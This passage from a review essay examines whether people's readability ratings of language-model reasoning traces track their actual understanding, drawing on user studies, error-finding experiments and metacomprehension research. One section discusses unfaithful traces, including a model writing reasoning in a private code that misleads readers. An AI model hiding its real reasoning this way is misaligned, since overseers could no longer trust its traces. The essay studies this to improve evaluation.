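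To create the answer key, the researchers split each trace into sentences and chose a target sentence. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else before the target, and had the same model write the next sentence again. The model always used its most likely next word, so the wording did not vary by chance. A language model then scored the similarity of the new sentence to the original target from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as influential if the two were very different. Each question offered one influential sentence and three others whose deletion made little difference.

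One problem says that Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. It asks for the total. The target sentence in Qwen3's trace was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Readers chose from these earlier sentences:

| Option | Sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle." | Most common choice |
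| B | "First, let me note down the information given." | |
| C | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | Correct according to the key |
| D | "That's straightforward." | |

When the researchers deleted C, the model began a sentence about using Charleston's number to find Toulouse's instead of multiplying 4 by 20. The researchers showed participants the start of that sentence as a hint. Most participants chose A, which is reasonable because the target uses the number four. But the trace repeats that number just before the target, so deleting A did not remove it from the trace.

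Average accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Readers did better on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%).

Accuracy was 28% for people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 30% for others. It was 28% for those with a bachelor's degree and 29% for those with a master's. Familiarity with reasoning traces, frequency of AI use and confidence made no significant difference either. The median time per question was 44 seconds, and spending longer didn't improve accuracy.

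These comparisons could have missed modest effects because the test did not separate readers well. Guessing on all 50 questions would give scores with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 8.6, so luck could account for about half the variance between readers.

### Readers who agree on the wrong answer

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, which is far more agreement than guessing would produce. The shared answer was correct on 10 of these 25 questions, or 40% (the abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions). Guessing would have produced about six correct answers, so the shared answers may have contained some information, but most were wrong.

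The readers made the same errors, so their agreement did not make their answers valid. A larger panel would only have made the researchers more certain about which wrong answer people preferred. Raters could also agree wrongly on readability if, for example, they all took short sentences and confident connecting words as signs that they had understood the argument.

### What the answer key measures

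The study is often relevant to claims about transparency, but it provides little evidence about readability itself. It examined causes inside the model, so it is closer to a test of faithfulness.

Lee and colleagues provide evidence that the meaning of a trace is a poor guide to these causes. Their annotators connected steps by meaning, and the researchers compared these connections with a measure of how strongly steps affected one another inside two models. The measure predicted the annotated connections no better than choosing the most recent steps did. The researchers checked 30 of the strongest mismatches by hand and concluded that annotation errors didn't explain the difference. A reader who followed the argument perfectly might therefore still fail the test by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg.

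Deleting one sentence at a time also has problems. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either may change nothing, and the key will list both as unimportant. Deletion can also change the next sentence without changing the direction of the reasoning. In a problem about an interrupted download, the researchers deleted "First, let me break down the problem into parts." The model then wrote "Let me break it down step by step", which nearly restored the deleted sentence. The key counted the deleted sentence as influential, but the original target might still have appeared a few sentences later.

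Some of the correct answers are sentences with almost no content. In a problem about discounted glasses, R1 calculates a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" According to the key, the influential sentence was "Okay, let's see." at the beginning of the trace. Without it, the model stated the total cost instead of questioning it. Most readers chose the sentence that worked out the discounted price.

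Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg would see this as a sign that models use language differently from people, but it could also be an accident. If the model was almost equally likely to question its answer or state it, any small change to the text might have changed which it did. To find out, researchers would need to sample many continuations with and without the sentence. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* notes that measures based on repeated sampling can take hundreds of runs per prompt. But checking only the 200 answer options in this test, with 100 continuations each, would take 20,000 short runs plus some for comparison, which is feasible.

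The result for Qwen3 is the oddest because readers scored 20.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Their preferences led them away from the correct option. Perhaps Qwen3's influential sentences tend to look unimportant, but a partly arbitrary answer key could have produced a similar score.

The overall average implies that about 26 of the questions used Qwen3's traces. If the correct options had been assigned at random, and half of the readers chose the same option on each question while the rest split evenly among the other options, accuracy would average 25%, with a standard deviation of nearly 3 percentage points. Qwen3's 21% therefore wouldn't be surprising. Chance doesn't explain R1's 37.8%, which is more than four standard deviations above 25%. Readers evidently understood something about which of R1's sentences mattered.

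### A follow-up and some contrary evidence

In the follow-up *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) cite the human study and offer a theory of why reading a trace might mislead. They compare a model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add only one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write whatever helped them continue, possibly in a private code, and leave out much of the work.

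They illustrate this with a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, subtract 10 whenever it read a number back, and still report 42 at the end. A reader who took the written numbers literally would misunderstand the calculation.

That shows what is possible but doesn't establish what models usually do. Levy and colleagues accept that training on human language may make models tend to use words with their ordinary meanings. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) supports this for problems that require combining several facts. Editing the content of a stated step changed the final answer in 88.2% of 873 cases.

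Changing the step's text changed the answer more often than changing the model's internal representation of it. The gap was 11.4 percentage points on matched cases, which suggests that experiments on the text somewhat overstate a step's influence. For the weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B, the internal test's success rate fell from 68.4% on the shortest problems to 29.7% on the longest.

This doesn't directly contradict the human study, because changing a fact and checking the effect on the final answer is a different test from deleting a sentence and checking the effect on the next sentence. Language models also do poorly at identifying important steps from text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), model judges looked for steps that changed the chance of reaching the final answer. Even the best judge without special training scored only about a ninth of the highest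 score possible given the noise in the answer key.

To study readability, researchers could ask the same readers which earlier sentence each target sentence relies on for its meaning, and which sentence's removal changed what the model wrote. The answer key for the first question would come from independent annotators, and the key for the second from repeated sampling. Readers who did well on the first question but badly on the second would have understood the text but not what influenced the model's output. If they did badly on both, the trace would be hard to follow, regardless of how readable they rated it.

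## Studies that compare ratings with performance

To find out whether readability ratings reflect understanding, researchers need to collect ratings and test results from the same people. Three studies have collected opinions and test results from people who read language models' reasoning, but no reader rated a trace's readability and then took a test on that same trace, so the evidence is indirect.

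### Six formats and planted errors

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out a solution. Their 50 participants came from university classes. GPT-5 wrote the solutions to school arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions that required combining several passages. The researchers kept 27 problems for which all six solutions reached the right answer, so that differences in correctness wouldn't influence the ratings.

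The plain step-by-step format came from prompting the model to think step by step. For Plan-and-Solve, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. For Least-to-Most, it split the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order. For Buffer of Thoughts, it applied a template taken from earlier solutions. The other two formats were a direct answer and a set of separately generated solutions with a majority vote.

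Each participant read three problems in all six formats. In the first problem, they picked out the important steps. In the second, they looked for errors the researchers had planted in some solutions. In the third, they rated how easy each solution was to understand. At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful for evaluating AI output.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Ease of understanding (1–5) | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct solutions |
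|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 11 of 50 | 4.12 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Direct answer | 3 | 3.66 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 | 3.62 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Several solutions and a vote | 0 | 3.61 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Least-to-Most | 11 | 3.28 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 | 3.08 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

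(The remaining five participants saw no difference or weren't sure. Participants judged the separately generated solutions one by one, so that row has more responses.)

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, with 26% of the vote, but participants located its errors only 57.1% of the time. The plain format had the best results for finding errors and the highest rating for ease. Preference and rated ease therefore need separate treatment. A rank correlation shows how far two measures put the formats in the same order:

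$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of formats and $d$ is the difference between a format's two ranks. For ease and error location, the squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/210, or about 0.49. The same calculation, adjusted for ties, gives the other values:

| | Locating errors | Avoiding false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.06 | −0.44 |
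| Rated ease of understanding | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Rated ease seems to be the better predictor of performance, but six formats are too few for a firm conclusion. With six formats, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The correlation of 0.49 between rated ease and error location also depends heavily on the plain format, and falls to 0.10 without it. Least-to-Most is the clearest exception, since participants rated it harder to understand than most other formats but found its errors 90.5% of the time.

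The result for preference is also less striking than it first appears, because Plan-and-Solve won by only two votes and the final question was about helpfulness, which includes much more than being easy to follow. When Lim and colleagues asked which format showed most clearly how the model had solved the problem, 21 people chose the plain format and 11 chose Plan-and-Solve. But 16 people said Plan-and-Solve made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and only 4 said this of the plain format. The readers' favorite therefore depended on the question, and a study that reported only one of these questions would have missed this.

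The percentages for locating errors exclude participants who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. The gap between formats is still large when everyone is counted, with participants locating 21 of 24 errors (88%) in the plain format and 12 of 24 (50%) in Plan-and-Solve. Participants noticed that something was wrong 92% to 96% of the time in every format, so the formats differed in how well they could locate the error.

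Readers may have found it harder to locate the wrong step in Plan-and-Solve solutions for reasons unrelated to readability. If a mistake appears in the plan and again where the model carries the plan out, a reader could reasonably choose either step, but the researchers counted only one as correct. The planted errors may also have been unclear, since none of the 12 people who found the right step in this format also identified the type of error correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for the plain format. Only six Plan-and-Solve solutions had planted errors, so one or two awkward ones could have lowered the result considerably.

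The false alarms are even weaker evidence. Participants raised five with Least-to-Most and two with the plain format. Lim and colleagues emphasize that the rate was 2.7 times as high with Least-to-Most, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Participants also saw the same solution six times. Some versions in the error-finding task were correct, so a participant could notice that one version gave a different number from the others without following the reasoning. Random ordering spread this advantage across the formats but didn't remove it. Participants rated ease on a different problem, so nobody rated a text they had checked for errors. The comparison therefore has to use averages for six formats instead of hundreds of individual judgments.

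Participants agreed only modestly on which steps were important. For the key step, the one that led most directly to the answer, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.11 for Buffer of Thoughts to 0.37 for the set of separate solutions. For the step that introduced an important supporting fact, it ranged from 0.05 for Least-to-Most to 0.48 for the direct answer. The plain format had an alpha of 0.30 for the key step and 0.07 for the supporting fact. People who disagree about which steps matter can evidently still find errors, at least in short solutions.

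These solutions averaged only 3.79 steps, so someone who picked a step at random would find the error about a quarter of the time. Participants read solutions that GPT-5 wrote in response to a prompt, because OpenAI doesn't show the model's raw traces. A reader can keep four steps in mind and compare them, but can't do that with a raw trace of 15,000 tokens. The study is therefore more useful for comparing ways to present a solution than for judging whether people can follow raw reasoning.

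### Law school questions with and without traces

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Explaining Too Much?*. They gave 559 people a chatbot to help with ten logical reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's final answers. Another saw each answer with a short summary of the chatbot's reasoning. The third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

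The researchers chose problems that the chatbots would get wrong half the time, so a participant who always copied the chatbot's answer could expect to score about 5 out of 10.

| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
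| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Practical quality, such as clarity and ease of use (−3 to +3) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

People with full traces solved 0.72 fewer problems than people with answers only, but they trusted the chatbot more and thought they had done equally well. They also gave it the highest score for practical quality. That score is the study's closest equivalent to a readability rating, although it covered the whole chatbot and not just the trace.

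The full-trace group also used a different model, the smaller gpt-oss-20b, whose traces are visible, so the group's lower scores can't be attributed entirely to the traces. The researchers matched the two models' scores on the ten problems, but participants could ask unlimited follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have handled those better. The models could also have made different kinds of mistakes or written in different styles.

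A second complication is the button, which Fernandes and colleagues added to encourage people to think before seeing the answer. They argue that it should have helped, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Someone who didn't press it would have had to work out the model's conclusion from the trace, which is a different task from checking an answer already on the screen.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points, but the two groups' scores were practically the same. This is good evidence that showing some reasoning can improve people's opinion of a chatbot without improving their performance. The finding that full traces made people perform worse remains tentative, because this comparison tested summaries rather than raw traces.

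Workload didn't differ significantly between the groups, although Bhambri and colleagues found much higher workload scores for raw traces. One likely reason is that participants here could skip the trace. In the full-trace group, 35% said they relied on the model mainly for answers, 10% described the trace as a burden, and a few asked the chatbot to shorten it. Solving ten hard problems may also have taken so much effort that reading the trace added little to the total workload.

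Participants in all three groups were poor judges of their own performance, even though the researchers had offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate. The correlations between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant. Participants who reported more planning and checking of their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

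The researchers also asked for confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100, and calculated a Brier score:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ divided by 100, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who put 50 for every answer would score 0.25. The average scores were 0.289 for answers only, 0.296 for summaries and 0.342 for full traces, so on average, participants' confidence was less accurate than a constant 50.

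### What readers of raw traces missed

Felder and colleagues' 18 participants found DeepSeek-R1's raw traces harder to work with than two interactive diagrams. The study also tested comprehension. It asked participants to summarize the model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident, and estimate what percentage of its reasoning went into checking its work. Participants then judged whether the answer was correct and rated the logical soundness of the reasoning.

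| | Raw text | Timeline | Nested boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100, median) | 20.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Quality of strategy summary (0–2, median) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Error in estimated share of checking (percentage points, median) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
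| Logical soundness (1–5, median) | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The largest difference is in the estimates of how much of each trace was checking, but that test unfairly favored the diagrams over the raw text. Both diagrams displayed the correct percentage, so participants only had to copy it. The true shares for the three traces were 65.3%, 88.3% and 45.5%. Rounding these to whole numbers produces errors of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 points, with a median of 0.3, the same as in the results.

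Readers of the raw text had to estimate the share themselves, and the instructions may have left some doubt about what to count. The researchers treated each line of the trace as one step and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the lines. A reader who estimated by words or reading time could reasonably reach a different percentage, so part of the 14.6-point error may come from measuring the trace differently.

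People can approve of a trace without clearly knowing what the model did in most of it. Readers of the raw text gave its logic a median of 4 out of 5. One participant was surprised by how much of the reasoning was re-evaluation, which only the diagrams had made obvious. The soundness ratings could still be right, because a proof can be sound however many times its author checked it. Of the 18 readers, 17 correctly judged the model's answer, though many people could have solved the problems without the trace. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total.

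Some of the ratings did match performance. Raw traces had the worst ratings for ease and workload, and readers wrote the weakest summaries of them. But the diagrams contained summaries of each phase, which probably helped with that task. The timeline, however, had the best ease ratings and the fewest correct answers about when the model became confident. Four people using the diagrams chose a much earlier step than the one in the answer key. One explained that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase, which is a sensible reading, although the researchers counted it as an error.

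### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take in information. According to Fernandes and colleagues, Fisher and Oppenheimer's research shows that fluent explanations can increase people's sense of understanding even when their understanding hasn't improved. Readers can't directly measure how well they understand something, so they rely partly on how smoothly the reading went. But they can read smoothly without connecting the steps or noticing a false one.

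A reader could accurately rate the first section's incorrect trace about average speed 5 out of 5 for readability. That rating becomes a problem only if the reader or the researcher takes it as evidence that the reader understood why the average speed is 40 km/h and not 45.

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether something similar explained their participants' overestimates. People who saw traces or summaries found the chatbot more interesting and enjoyable, and people who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate their scores more. In their statistical model, enjoyment accounted for an effect of 0.067 standard deviations in the full-trace group (95% interval 0.018 to 0.129). That is about 0.14 of a problem, or a fifth of the difference in overestimation between the full-trace and answer-only groups. Trust had no clear effect once the model included enjoyment.

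This is consistent with an effect of fluency, but it's fairly weak evidence for one. The researchers measured enjoyment after the task, so people who thought they had done well may have enjoyed the chatbot more for that reason. The questions were about interest and excitement rather than ease of reading. Most of the full-trace group's extra overestimation remained unexplained.

An explanation may affect people's trust in a system even if it has no useful content. Fernandes and colleagues cite work by Eiband and colleagues that found this effect with empty justifications. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a related effect with language models, in an experiment where participants could not check the model's answers. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made them more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

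### How well people judge their own comprehension

Education researchers have studied this question for decades with ordinary texts. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. The researchers calculate a correlation for each person, often Goodman and Kruskal's gamma:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of texts in which the person gave the higher rating to the text with the better test score, and $D$ is the number in which they gave it to the other text. Ties don't count.

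*Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports that the average gamma is usually around 0.25 to 0.27. A gamma of 0.27 means that people put about 63.5% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random ratings. In the abstract of their meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring their learning and comprehension.

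These figures describe how well one person can judge their own understanding. Published readability scores usually average the ratings of many readers, but averaging doesn't remove errors that readers share. Readers shared errors in the causal-step test, and fluent writing is likely to mislead many readers in the same direction.

People judge their comprehension much better if they first try to recall the text. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes research in which adults' average gamma rose from 0.27 to about 0.70 when they wrote down keywords some time after reading and before rating their understanding. At 0.70, they would put 85% of pairs in the right order. Presumably, people who struggle to recall the main points realize that they understood less than they thought.

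Researchers could use this method with reasoning traces by asking readers to list the main steps from memory before rating their understanding. They should still collect a readability rating immediately after reading, because the delayed rating partly measures memory. A reader could follow a trace easily and still remember little of it an hour later, as many people find with mathematical proofs.

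The standard experiment would also fill the main gap in the three trace studies. Each person could read six short traces, rate each one, and then take a test on it. The rating should come first because people who struggle with the questions may lower their opinion of the text. If ratings and scores were unrelated, the rank correlation over six traces would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 across readers. Averaging over 100 readers would reduce the standard error to about 0.045, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.27 from zero. Reading six 300-word traces would take each person less than eight minutes.

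A survey at the end of the session can't replace these separate ratings. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures perceptions after four rounds of checking and correcting a model's answers. Researchers can use the results to compare participants or the two kinds of reasoning shown to different groups, but not to test whether a participant performed better on the answers they found easier to follow.

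### Preferences that change with the task

The task people have while reading also affects which explanations they like. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online workers 24 photographs of meals and asked them to decide whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI made a recommendation for each photograph, and a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

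The AI's explanations either listed the main ingredients it had recognized or showed four meals it had classed as similar. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 65 saw explanations, with ingredient lists for half of the photographs and similar meals for the other half.

Most participants (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with examples of similar meals. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 81% with ingredients and 78% with similar meals, which wasn't a significant difference. Overall accuracy was about the same for both explanations because the AI was right most of the time. A study that measured only preference, or only overall accuracy, would have missed the difference in how well people caught errors.

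Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations didn't show the difference either, since they were about the same for both explanations. This matters especially for readability studies, which tend to ask the same kind of question.

In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same photographs and similar explanations but had to predict what the AI would decide. Of these, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, reversing the first experiment's result. People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both kinds of explanation, getting 64% right.

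Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. People can't predict the AI's decision without studying the explanation, so they prefer the kind that takes less work. Participants did rate ingredient lists as more demanding. People making their own decisions can skip the explanation and follow the recommendation. The researchers suspect that a list of ingredients then makes the AI look competent even to someone who hasn't examined the list.

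A follow-up with eleven people supports this account. They made their own decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers also repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

Most readability studies resemble the prediction experiment because raters know they are supposed to study the text. A customer who wants an answer may barely look at the trace. Ratings from attentive readers are the right evidence about whether a trace can be followed, but they could be a poor guide to what customers will like or whether customers will catch mistakes. It is uncertain how strongly this applies to reasoning traces, because the explanations in these experiments were lists and photographs that took seconds to take in.

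### Where opinions and performance agreed

Opinions were more accurate in these studies when the difference was large or the question was close to the task. In the experiment with meals, people who saw either kind of explanation answered correctly 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations. They also found the AI more helpful (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5) and thought they understood its recommendations slightly better (3.84 against 3.67). So people's ratings correctly favored having an explanation, but their preferences didn't identify which kind would help them catch errors.

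Lim and colleagues asked participants which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong. Least-to-Most (13 votes) and the plain format (10 votes) came first and second, and these were also the two formats in which participants had located errors most reliably. Participants answered after the error-finding task, so they could draw on recent experience. The agreement didn't extend to the rest of the list, as Buffer of Thoughts came third in the vote but last in the test.

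In the LSAT experiment, participants' confidence in individual answers also gave some indication of whether those answers were right. On average, participants were 5 to 7 points more confident, on the 100-point scale, when they were right than when they were wrong. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect answer from the same person about 56% to 59% of the time, counting ties as half, which is only a little better than the 50% expected by chance. Traces didn't improve this figure.
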